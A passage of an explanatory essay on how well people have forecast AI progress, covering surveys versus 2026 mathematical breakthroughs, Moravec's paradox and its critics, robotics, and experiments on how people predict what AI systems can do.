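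LEAP's experts seem to have expected the mathematics to come before general AI. Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that in June 2026 their median date for AGI was 2050. LEAP defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top tenth of human experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. But the two forecasts come from different rounds, and "substantially helping" is an easier target than solving a problem outright, so differences in the questions may partly explain the order.

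### Mathematics in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI released an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is to determine whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. Mathematicians were already arguing about AI's effect on their field, and in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) asked graduate students and postdocs how AI was changing their work and careers.

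Two months later, on November 20, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, having worked on it with Anthropic's model Claude (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). The hypothesis says roughly that the prime numbers stay close to their expected distribution. The proof, which also covers a broader statement called the generalised Riemann hypothesis, consists of about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. By the next day it had passed the checks of the organisations behind Lean, and other mathematicians had run it too. We can therefore know that the proof is correct without waiting for referees, though people still dispute what it shows about machine intelligence.

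The December 2024 date was therefore about 28 years too late. LEAP's experts are harder to fault, because they had given the result a 10% chance, and one in ten results given that chance should happen. They expected even less that the rest of mathematics would follow so quickly. Todd notes that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Someone who believed the researchers' dates in 2024 would have seen no reason to prepare for machines that can do original mathematics. Relying on the order of the dates instead might have led them to conclude in September 2026 that human-level AI had arrived, even though machines still could not do every human task better and more cheaply, and electricians were still wiring houses.

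### FrontierMath and Todd's scoring

Forecasts about benchmarks can often be checked sooner than forecasts about events decades away. FrontierMath is a benchmark of hundreds of original problems written by mathematicians, many of which take an expert hours or days. Its answers can be checked by computer and are very hard to guess. In LEAP, the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50%. Among the experts, 23% expected a score of at least 90% by then.

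Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, was more optimistic than most. He forecast that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It scored about 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

In October 2026 Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual AI progress. He found that the general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July.

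Company leaders came closest, but they erred slightly the other way, expecting progress too soon. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18. He also ranks *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes off very quickly, among the most accurate forecasts, since events have moved at 70–90% of its pace. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had earlier estimated that progress on its measurable predictions was at about 65% of the forecast pace, and they raised this to about 75% in July. Both belong to the group that published the scenario.

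Todd describes two mistakes in his own forecasts. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often picked a figure halfway between the fast trend and the slower one before it, but progress continued at the faster rate. He also misread percentages. When scores grow by a constant factor, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, but he had been treating it as more like going from 10% to 12%. He says he had corrected both habits by the end of 2025 and forecast better afterwards.

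He did worse on the Millennium problems, giving AI a 7% chance of solving one by December 2027. He had not expected models to master FrontierMath so soon, and he thought there might be a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and "genuinely novel insights". Almost nobody foresaw what happened, though Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, predicted it in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

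Forecasters did not always underestimate progress, even on FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 40% for the end of 2025 and an actual score of 40.7%. People who answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 had an advantage, because the announcement raised the best score from 2% to 24%. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, that score already exceeded the median end-of-2025 forecast among people who answered before the announcement. People who answered afterwards gave much higher figures. A forecaster who writes for the blog Planned Obsolescence registered predictions that same month, which were somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

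### Wording, pace and what the task requires

A forecast date can be wrong for at least three reasons. The wording of the question may have influenced the answer, the forecaster may have misjudged how fast AI in general would improve, or the forecaster may have misjudged what the task requires. Hofstadter's mistake about chess was of the third kind, which the surveys only partly separate from the other two.

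Wording has a large effect on forecasts. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the raw answers from 2023 in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*. When one group was asked how long it would take for high-level machine intelligence to have a 50% chance of arriving, the typical answer was 20 years. When another group was asked for the chance that it would arrive within 40 years, the typical answer was 50%, which put the same probability twice as far away. Adamczewski also pooled the tasks and occupations questions and took the median of the curves instead of the mean, which moved the headline date for human-level AI from 2047 to 2073. He is unsure that the median is the better choice. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, adds that researchers who are optimistic about AI may be more likely to end up in such surveys.

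Sometimes it is unclear what a respondent's number means. LEAP asked its experts to predict which of three scenarios, from slow to rapid progress, the panel would choose in 2030 as the best description of the world. Murphy and colleagues read the answers as a 23% chance of rapid progress. A critic responding to *Introducing LEAP* objected that respondents were predicting shares of a vote, which are different from probabilities. For example, a forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may think the candidate is nearly certain to win.

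Strict criteria can exclude some of AI's achievements in mathematics from a forecasting question. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), a question on a public forecasting site, requires an AI that operates independently and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal. A proof that a mathematician found with Claude and published as code would not count, even if correct. The median forecast was December 2033 in January 2025 and had moved to December 2035 by June 2026, three months before the Navier–Stokes solution, though only 17 people had made forecasts.

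Even so, wording can't account for most of the error on the Millennium problems. In 2023, after curve-fitting, respondents who named years put high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, compared with 24 years for both groups combined. If the forecast for the Millennium problems shifted in the same proportion, it would fall from 27 years to about 19, or roughly 2042, which is still 16 years late.

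Faster progress than expected explains more, as Todd's account of his own errors suggests, but it can't be the whole explanation either. In October 2023, researchers expected a Millennium Prize problem to be solved in 27 years, and it took about three. If they were wrong only about speed, progress was nine times as fast as they thought. Machines would then have been able to wire a house in about two years instead of 17, by the autumn of 2025, and high-level machine intelligence would have arrived in the middle of 2026 instead of after 24 years. Neither happened. One very early success could be luck, since a 50% date is the middle of a wide range. Machines also succeeded at the Putnam competition and at proving publishable theorems decades early, but these skills are related, so the three successes together may amount to little more than one surprise.

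AI improved much faster at mathematics than at some other work. Mathematics may require fewer human abilities than researchers assumed, or companies may have put more money and talent into it than into tasks like wiring houses. AI Impacts tried to rule out the second explanation by asking what a well-funded lab could do if it chose to, but a respondent in 2023 could hardly have known what years of concentrated effort would achieve. The written reasons are better evidence, because Todd and LEAP's doubters both expected a gap between solving set problems and making discoveries, and that gap turned out to be small or short-lived.

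The results in mathematics also refute less than Deep Blue did. Claude is a general-purpose model, so a researcher who thought a Millennium problem needed broad abilities may still be right. The mistake was thinking it needed nearly all human abilities, including an electrician's.

Two forecasts in the 2016 survey are the clearest sign that researchers misjudged what tasks require. The same population of researchers, answering questions in the same format, expected machines to fold laundry at a shop worker's speed by about 2022 and to match the best Putnam entrants by about 2050. In 2025, DeepSeekMath-V2 outscored every human entrant on the Putnam paper, while robots were still slower than people at folding shirts. The laundry forecast was too early and the mathematics forecast too late, whereas a general mistake about the pace of progress would have shifted both in the same direction.

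## Moravec's paradox: why effortless skills were taken for simple ones

Roboticists had described the mistake about laundry and the Putnam long before the 2016 survey. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University wrote that it was "comparatively easy" to make computers play checkers or take intelligence tests as well as adults do, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. The paradox is named after Moravec, though Marvin Minsky of MIT and the roboticist Rodney Brooks made similar observations in the same decade.

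Most people know a broader version of Moravec's paradox. In 1994 the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the main lesson of 35 years of AI research was that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". Moravec had compared a few skills on the computers of his day. He did not claim that the harder a task is for people, the easier it is for machines, and he did not expect perception to stay too hard for them.

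Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, pictured human abilities as a landscape, with arithmetic and rote memory in the lowlands, chess and theorem-proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He compared computer power to a rising flood that had reached the foothills, and he expected it to cover the peaks within another half-century.

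### Old skills and new ones

Moravec explained the pattern by evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has kept whatever made them better at it. The brain areas responsible are large and efficient, and they work without conscious effort, so seeing feels easy. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are still bad at it. Moravec wrote that it is "not all that intrinsically difficult; it just seems so when we do ...". Engineers therefore have a higher standard to meet when they try to match human vision than when they try to match human logic.

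If Moravec was right, people also misjudge what counts as great skill. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* gives the example of Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, who is good at chess only compared with other people.

In 1998 Moravec put numbers on the difference, using MIPS, or millions of computer instructions per second. The retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, detects edges and movements at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take

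1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, and scaling up from the retina gives an estimate of 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second) for the whole brain. Moravec rated people at less than one instruction a second when they calculate deliberately. From 1960 to 1990, most AI researchers worked on computers of about 1 MIPS, which could do sums over a million times faster than a person but were a thousand times too slow to do the work of a retina.

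John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had rejected an earlier version of this argument. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level vision even with a billion times more processing power. He also thought existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if someone programmed them well enough. Moravec later allowed, in Edge's *Ripples and Puddles*, that the hardware might be enough for reasoning, but he called the idea "preposterous" for sensing, because eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second.

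Moravec was partly right. He expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS (100 trillion instructions a second) before 2030, and a high-end graphics card from 2025 performs about 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second. But nobody sells a program for that card that can move a robot around a kitchen as well as a person can move around one, so computing power was not the only thing missing.

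The evolutionary account is hard to test because nobody can rerun evolution. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) proposes using variation in people's ability as an indirect measure. If selection has had a long time to perfect a skill, people should all be about equally good at it, so the tasks on which people differ least should be the hardest to automate. People do differ far more at chess than at picking up a cup, but everyone practises picking up cups every day, and equal practice alone could make them equally good at it.

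### What people cannot see themselves doing

Evolution may explain why vision is hard for machines, but not why researchers expected it to be easy. Minsky's explanation came from a project he and Seymour Papert began in the late 1960s, to combine a mechanical hand, a television camera and a computer into a robot that could build with children's blocks. In *Easy Things Are Hard*, a chapter of his book *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky recalls that this took several years and hundreds of small programs. Some found the edges of the blocks in the camera image, and others used touch to check that a block was where it seemed to be. The robot even needed a rule against taking blocks for the top of its tower from the tower itself, which no adult would think of mentioning to a child.

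Minsky concluded that "we're least aware of what our minds do best". A mental process that works well runs without attention, so people have nothing to report about it. Long division is slow and error-prone, so people notice every step. If they judge how complicated a task is by the steps they remember, long division will seem complicated and recognising a cup will seem to involve almost nothing.

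He also thought that common sense really is more complicated than most expertise. In another chapter, *Uncommon Sense*, he notes that a 1956 program solved hard logic problems and a 1961 program solved college-level calculus problems, but that robots could not stack blocks into simple towers until the 1970s. The early programs each contained at most about a hundred facts, most of them alike. A child building a house of blocks uses knowledge of shape, colour, space, time, support and balance, and each kind has to be represented in its own way.

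Not knowing how a skill works can also make it look harder than it is. Minsky's 1982 paper *Why People Think Computers Can't* argued that people take their own everyday ideas for granted and see a mysterious gift only when somebody else has an idea they would not have had. They know equally little about where either idea came from. So a skill whose workings are hidden seems simple if everyone has it and beyond any machine if few people do. Dreyfus's forecast that chess programs would get stuck is an example. Minsky's answer to such arguments was that a person's difficulty in imagining how something could be done doesn't make it impossible.

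Some of the work also happens outside the brain, where people tend to overlook it. Discover Magazine's *The 4 Fallacies of Artificial Intelligence* reports an example from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. When a person jumps off a wall, muscles, tendons and ligaments absorb much of the landing by themselves, while a robot often has to measure and calculate its joint angles.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi had made a related point in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), writing that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick a friend's face out of a crowd, but few can describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. In 2014 the economist David Autor applied this idea to jobs, arguing that tasks are hard to automate when people can't state the rules they follow, because programmers have to write those rules down. He called this Polanyi's paradox.

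Autor's version leads to different forecasts from Pinker's. It implies that machines will have trouble with cleaning and cooking, but also with work that needs intuition, creativity or persuasion, which people find hard too. It also stops applying once machines can learn from examples, because then nobody has to state the rules. AlphaGo, for example, learned to judge moves this way.

### Vision, driving and housework

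In July 1966 Papert asked MIT's summer students to build a significant part of a visual system. They would start by separating objects from their background and eventually write a program that named the objects by matching them against a list of known ones. The common retelling, that he planned to solve vision in one summer, exaggerates the project. But Papert, who mocked Dreyfus for lacking imagination about algorithms, still badly underestimated the task.

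Computers became good at naming objects in ordinary photographs only around 2012. That year AlexNet, a neural network trained on about 1.2 million labelled examples, won a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the next-best entry. Its designers used a learning method, the labelled examples and two fast graphics processors, without having worked out how people see.

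Forecasts about driving were first too pessimistic and then too optimistic. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task that would be very hard to automate, because they could hardly imagine anyone discovering the rules a driver follows. A desert race for driverless vehicles, held that March by the US military's research agency, seemed to support them. The best entrant covered about seven of the roughly 140 miles.

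Five vehicles finished the next race in 2005, and Google began a driverless car project in 2009. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use such cars within five years. In 2016 Elon Musk promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. Researchers were optimistic too. Discover Magazine lists driving among the tasks that respondents to AI Impacts' first survey expected machines to master relatively quickly.

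Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless ride service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and it now sells rides in several American cities. Levy and Murnane were right that nobody could write the rules down, but engineers found they could train much of the system on examples instead. The optimists of the 2010s made the mistake Minsky had described. Drivers constantly handle odd situations, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light, and they do it so easily that they forget how many there are.

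Of the three, housework is the furthest from solved. *Helix Loads the Dishwasher*, from the American humanoid robot maker Figure, explains why this simple-sounding chore is hard. The robot has to separate dishes from a cluttered stack, turn them round, pass them from hand to hand and fit them into a rack with about a centimetre to spare, and every load is different. *π0.5* (2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, identifies unfamiliar homes as the main difficulty. Robots could already dance and fold laundry, but they struggled with even simple tasks in a new home.

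Figure tested this directly in September 2026. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that the company's robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 unfamiliar homes, and that a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. The robots succeeded in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour. But 56% is still far too low for a household, because a robot with five such chores would finish all of them only about 6% of the time if its failures were independent (0.56^5 ≈ 0.055).

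People can already buy a household robot, though not one that works alone. A humanoid called NEO, from the company 1X, costs $20,000, but Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) reports that a human operator in a virtual-reality headset controls it. NEO's hands have touch sensors and can control how hard they grip, but Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, thinks it lacks reliable autonomy. Experts told CBS News in August that wide adoption would take years (*Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*).

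### A selected sample of tasks

In January 2026 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that the paradox is neither true nor useful. His essay *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* points out that nobody had tested it. A test would need a sample of tasks, each rated for how hard it is for people and for machines. He thinks researchers have only looked at the interesting tasks, which are easy for one and hard for the other. Nobody writes papers about tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring how bright an image is. Tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs, attract little serious work because there is so little progress to report.

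A small example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose there are 100 tasks, 25 of each kind, and that researchers forget 20 of the tasks in each of the two boring groups:

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 25, of which 5 remain | 25, all remain |
| Hard for people | 25, all remain | 25, of which 5 remain |

For a table like this, with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the correlation between the two kinds of difficulty is

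(ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

With all 100 tasks, ad and bc are both 25 × 25, so the correlation is zero. With the 60 that remain, it is (5 × 5 − 25 × 25) / 900 = −600 / 900, or about −0.67. Of the 30 remaining tasks that people find easy, 25 are hard for machines. Anyone who saw only those 30 would think that a task people find easy has an 83% chance of being hard for a machine, but the figure for the full set is 50%.

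Allen Newell, an AI pioneer who had expected a great deal from chess, made a similar complaint in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* (1983), five years before Moravec's book. He describes how the early field split into two groups. One wrote programs that proved theorems and played games, while the other worked on recognising letters, speech and images, tasks the first group thought intellectually trivial. Newell writes that this split gave rise to a "myth" that higher reasoning is easy to automate and that the abilities people share with animals are very hard. By 1971 the two groups were so far apart that the main AI conference decided to stop accepting papers purely on pattern recognition.

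The selection argument is a good objection to Pinker's slogan but a much weaker one to what Moravec wrote. Moravec compared checkers with the skills of a one-year-old, and he was right about both for the computers of 1988, no matter how many other tasks there are. The argument also doesn't justify using how hard a task is for people to judge how hard it is for machines. People who do this assume a strong positive correlation between the two, and their guesses would still be worthless if the correlation were zero rather than negative.

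The true correlation is also unclear, because there is no natural way to count tasks. Folding a towel and folding a shirt could be one task or two, and Narayanan describes the number of tasks in each boring group as endless. A task's difficulty rating can also depend on the size of the problem. Narayanan puts NP-complete problems among those that will probably always be hard for AI, and a standard example is finding the shortest route through many points. No known method is fast for every such problem, but by 2006 a program had found the provably shortest route through 85,900 points, while a person would struggle with 50. At any size a person might attempt, this task is hard for people and easy for machines.

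Researchers have since measured difficulty for people and for machines on the same tasks, and whether the results fit Moravec's paradox depends on which tasks they chose. Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, gave 100 puzzles of five types to people and to three AI models. They measured difficulty for people by the time taken and for models by the amount of reasoning text produced. Within a single type of puzzle, what was harder for people was usually harder for the models too, with average correlations between 0.59 and 0.72. When the researchers pooled all five types, the correlations turned negative, between −0.51 and −0.32. Most of the reversal came from two types. Combining four numbers to make 24 was the hardest type for people and the easiest for every model. Finding the shortest way through a maze was the hardest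 for the models but easier than average for people.

In two benchmarks that weren't designed to test the paradox, tasks that are harder for people are mostly harder for AI too. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests AI agents on long computer tasks. Agents did badly on 76.3% of the tasks rated hard for people, 57.4% of the medium ones and 44.4% of the easy ones. *CogToM* (2026) tests how well language models reason about what other people know and feel. On most of its tasks, the models' accuracy was close to the rate at which two human experts agreed on the answers. The exceptions seem to fit the paradox, since on the perception tasks the experts agreed every time but the models were right less than 30% of the time. Neither benchmark includes physical work, where the gap between people and machines is widest.

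### Reasoning after January 2026

Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary story. When Moravec wrote that reasoning was easy for machines, he had in mind programs like STRIPS, which planned how to stack blocks in a simplified world. Narayanan replies that such programs worked only where someone had specified all the rules, and that reasoning about the real world needs common sense, which the paradox counts as hard. He suspects that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill, and that it can't be learned without the older abilities. Reading fits this suspicion, because it is only about 5,000 years old but depends on vision. Moravec dates the first good programs for reading printed text to the end of the 1980s, three decades after the first program that proved theorems.

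Events later in 2026 went against part of this. In January Narayanan wrote that AI could not yet replace human expertise in open-ended fields such as law and scientific research, and that much of his work rests on the idea that superhuman AI reasoning is a myth. By the end of November AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Even before the Riemann proof, Wang and colleagues judged that the latest systems were comparable to highly skilled human researchers. In January the Riemann hypothesis would have been an obvious example of a task that was hard for both people and machines.

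His own examples of such tasks are less useful for judging machine reasoning, because a machine could reason far better than any person and still fail at all of them. Building a Dyson sphere, a vast structure around a star to collect its energy, is mainly a construction job. A method for predicting stock prices stops working once enough traders use it. Some undeciphered ancient scripts may survive in too few inscriptions for anyone to decipher, however clever.

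However, he had suggested that AI might do better in some fields than in others because a machine improves fastest where it can check its answers at once. Mathematics, with its computer-checked proofs, is such a field, unlike law. So his explanation may be sound even though he was too pessimistic about research. His idea that reasoning can't be learned without older skills looks weaker, because the models that do this mathematics have never walked or picked anything up. But they learned from text written by people who had, and may have absorbed some of the underlying common sense that way.

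### Self-knowledge and forecasting

The slogan fails as a forecasting rule because it gets the order of events wrong. Computers became good at recognising objects around 2012, and Waymo was selling driverless rides to the public by 2020, but AI did not solve a Millennium problem until 2026. Vision is ancient and effortless, while research mathematics is recent and too hard for nearly everyone, so the slogan would have predicted the opposite order. The reverse rule, that what is hard for people is hard for machines, did no better when researchers used it to predict that AI would manage laundry decades before the Putnam. A forecaster who trusts either rule can be alarmed by progress in reasoning or falsely reassured about robots. Figure's jump from 9% to 56% came from adding one kind of data, which no one could have predicted from how people fold towels.

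Minsky's claim about self-knowledge has held up much better. It requires only that people can't tell from the inside how much work their minds are doing, not that the two kinds of difficulty are correlated. That explains Papert's summer plan and the promises about cars, and it would still be true if robots learned to do all the housework next year. Most of the support for it comes from engineers looking back on their own surprises, which is weaker evidence than experiments on how people predict what machines can do. The claim is a reason for forecasters to distrust the feeling that a task is simple, but it doesn't imply a date when a machine will do the task.

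## Experiments on how people predict what a machine can do

Since 2023, economists and computer scientists have tested something close to Minsky's claim about self-knowledge by showing people a machine's successes and failures and asking them to predict what else it can do. Most of these experiments used AI systems that are now obsolete, so the machines' scores matter little, but the findings about people are more likely to remain valid.

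### Ability minus difficulty

When people judge each other's skills, they usually assume that success depends on how able someone is and how hard the task is. Designers of school tests assume the same. Their statistical models, known as item response theory, give each person an ability a and each question a difficulty d. In a simple version, the chance of a correct answer is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

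where e is about 2.718. A person whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance, and the chance rises towards 100% as ability pulls ahead.

Suppose a pupil is equally likely to have an ability of +1 or −1. On an easy question, with difficulty −2, a stronger pupil would fail 4.7% of the time and a weaker one 26.9%. A failure raises the chance that the pupil is weaker from 50% to 0.269 / (0.269 + 0.047), or about 85%. On a hard question, with difficulty +2, a stronger pupil would fail 73.1% of the time and a weaker one 95.3%, so a failure raises the chance only to about 57%. Solving the hard question raises the chance that the pupil is stronger to about 85%, while solving the easy one raises it only to about 57%.

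This reasoning is sound for pupils, because a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the others, but it can fail for a machine. Suppose both questions have a difficulty of 0 for the machine. Failing either one then makes low ability about 73% likely. An observer who relies on human difficulty will overestimate that probability at 85% after a failure on the easy question and underestimate it at 57% after a failure on the hard one. The observer will also be too impressed if the machine solves the hard question.

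The economists Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this habit human projection: people assume that whatever makes a task hard for them makes it hard for a machine. They write the difficulty that an observer perceives as

perceived difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × machine difficulty

where λ runs from 0 (no projection) to 1 (full projection). They derive the formula from an observer who has only a vague impression of what the machine finds hard and fills the gap with what people find hard. The vaguer the impression, the larger λ becomes. If they are right, people who know a machine well should project less.

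### School mathematics

To test the idea, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks whose difficulty for humans was a poor predictor of a machine's performance. They collected 414 multiple-choice questions from TIMSS, an international mathematics test for pupils from fourth grade to high school, and gave them to adults online. They measured each question's human difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. They then put each question once to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT. ChatGPT got 82% right, compared with 67% for the adults, but it failed about a fifth of the questions at every level of human difficulty, including those that almost every adult could do. Human difficulty explained 0.2% of the variation in its results. Machine difficulty is harder to measure than this experiment suggests, as the next section explains.

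Another 222 people predicted how a randomly chosen test-taker had done, and 911 predicted how ChatGPT had done. Each person tried ten of the questions, estimated the chance that the test-taker or ChatGPT had answered each one correctly, and could earn a small bonus for accuracy. The researchers never mentioned difficulty, and they didn't tell those predicting ChatGPT's results anything about human test-takers.

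For every 10-point increase in how hard a question was for humans, participants' predictions of success fell by about 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. They gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance of answering the easiest questions correctly and 65% for the hardest, although its actual success rate hardly changed. They overestimated ChatGPT on easy questions and underestimated it on hard ones.

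The smaller slope for ChatGPT may partly reflect people's high opinion of computers, not just a weaker tendency to project human difficulty onto them. People also expect a brilliant student's results to fall slowly as questions get harder. Among the tenth of participants who thought most highly of the human test-takers, Dreyfuss and Raux found that the slope for humans was 3.5 points, almost the same as for ChatGPT.

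In a second task, participants predicted ChatGPT's result on a hard question, saw how it had done on a different question, then revised their prediction. On the fitted line, seeing it solve a very hard question raised their expectations about 13 points more than seeing it solve a very easy one. Seeing it fail a very easy question lowered them about 5 points more than seeing it fail a very hard one. Raux told Zaino (2025), in *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms*, that people overreact to "both hard successes and easy mistakes". In this experiment, difficulty mattered more when ChatGPT succeeded than when it failed, perhaps because the question participants had to predict was also hard. A success on a similar question is relevant even to someone who isn't thinking about ChatGPT's general ability.

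Dreyfuss and Raux do not call projection an error. A typical user does not know which tasks resemble a model's training data, and human difficulty is at least a starting point. How well projection works depends on the tasks. In the experiment with five types of puzzle described in the previous section, puzzles that took people longer than others of the same type also took AI models more reasoning, so someone who projected would have predicted quite well within a type. They would have done badly at comparing different types.

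### Dividing the work

Dreyfuss and Raux used two sets of mathematics problems to test whether users learn what a machine is good at after seeing many of its results. People solved 78% of the "blue" problems and 23% of the "green" ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. So the best plan was to give the blue problems to people and the green ones to the AI.

Their theory predicts that a manager who projects fully will never settle on this plan. After seeing the AI beat people on the green problems, the manager concludes that it is more capable and gives it the blue ones too. A manager who starts with a low opinion of the AI may never try it, and so never see evidence that would change that opinion. In a version of the theory where the AI keeps improving, such managers adopt it too late and then use it for too much.

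Participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to a person or to the AI, and saw whether each choice succeeded. They then made a final decision on who should do ten more problems of each colour. For 59 participants, the AI was called Morgan, had a humanlike logo and typed out its answers. The other 58 used the same AI but knew it only as a "black box". In the final decision, 34% of the Morgan group assigned every problem to the AI, compared with 15% of the black-box group. In the Morgan group 55% chose the best plan, and in the black-box group 73% did.

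An earlier sample of 309 people weakens the second result. They had also given everything to the AI less often when it was described as a black box, but they had not chosen the best plan any more often. Dreyfuss and Raux thought many of them had misjudged which colour was harder for people, so they ran the experiment again with the problems labelled "grade school" and "high school". The black-box description also lowered people's expectations of the AI in general. The difference in full adoption remained after the researchers controlled for participants' initial expectations.

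The mistake also had only a small effect on the score. The best plan would solve 14.4 of the 20 final problems on average, compared with 13.2 if the AI got them all and 10.1 if people did. In this case, trusting the AI too little would lower the score far more than trusting it too much. More than half of Morgan's users found the best plan, so full projection describes only some people.

### A chatbot for parents

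In practice, a machine's mistakes can look odd for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the task. Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData, matches each question to a library of answers that people have checked. When it goes wrong, it usually gives a good answer to a different question. Asked which car seat to buy, it might explain where in the car to install one, or it might recommend baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person could more easily make the first mistake by mishearing the question.

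Dreyfuss and Raux searched real conversations for pairs like this, in which parents rated both answers equally useless but found one mistake much more understandable. They then showed 905 current or expectant parents three good answers followed by two bad ones. Half saw the understandable mistakes and half saw the strange ones. Strange mistakes reduced confidence in the chatbot's accuracy by 80% more than understandable ones did, and reduced trust by 75% more. When the parents were offered a link to either Dewey or a collection of articles, 39% of those who had seen strange mistakes chose Dewey, compared with 49% of those who had seen understandable ones.

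Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group (about six people) and 3.3% of the second (about fifteen) used Dewey. These numbers are small, so the choice of link is better evidence. Parents who gave up on Dewey were probably misled, because users rated most of its answers as very useful. But nobody compared Dewey with other chatbots, and strange mistakes could be a warning sign in some of them.

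### One ability or several

The formula for pupils gives each person a single ability, and this is a second assumption that people may wrongly apply to machines. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 203 online workers in January 2023. Each worker answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities or mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI system. The researchers chose AI systems that were about as accurate as the human partners on each topic.

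Workers who never saw the real scores thought, on average, that the AI had beaten them by 3 points out of 12 and that a human partner had beaten them by 0.8. Feedback corrected most of this, but after 16 sets, workers with a high-scoring partner still rated the AI about 0.6 points above an equally accurate person.

Kelly and colleagues then fitted two versions of the ability model to the estimates, one with a single ability and one with a separate ability for each topic. The second version fitted better for both kinds of partner, so people noticed strengths and weaknesses. But they expected an AI's four abilities to be much more closely correlated than a person's, even after seeing its scores. The actual correlations were similar for people and AIs. Workers with a low-scoring AI partner lowered their estimates in all four topics after the first round, including two in which they were already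 underestimating it.

This "general intelligence" bias, as Kelly and colleagues call it, resembles Hofstadter's mistake about chess. People who expect a machine's abilities to come together will overestimate what else a champion chess program can do, and will also infer too much from a failure. A machine with only one outstanding skill seems hardly possible to them, so they judge as if they had set the narrow system's chance of success too low in Bayes' rule.

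Another of their results is evidence against human projection. When workers felt they had done badly on a set, they lowered their estimates for a human partner but barely changed them for an AI. A model in which workers judged the AI independently of themselves also fitted slightly better than one in which they applied their own sense of difficulty to it. This may be compatible with the mathematics experiment, where human difficulty also had less effect on predictions about the machine. The two experiments also measured difficulty differently. A worker's feeling about 12 mixed trivia questions is a much less precise measure than the share of adults who fail one mathematics problem.

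### Nineteen thousand generalisations

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) covered a much wider range of subjects, from law and chemistry to logic puzzles, using questions from 79 tasks in two AI benchmarks. Each participant estimated the chance that a language model would answer one question correctly, saw its answer to another, and could then change the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such examples.

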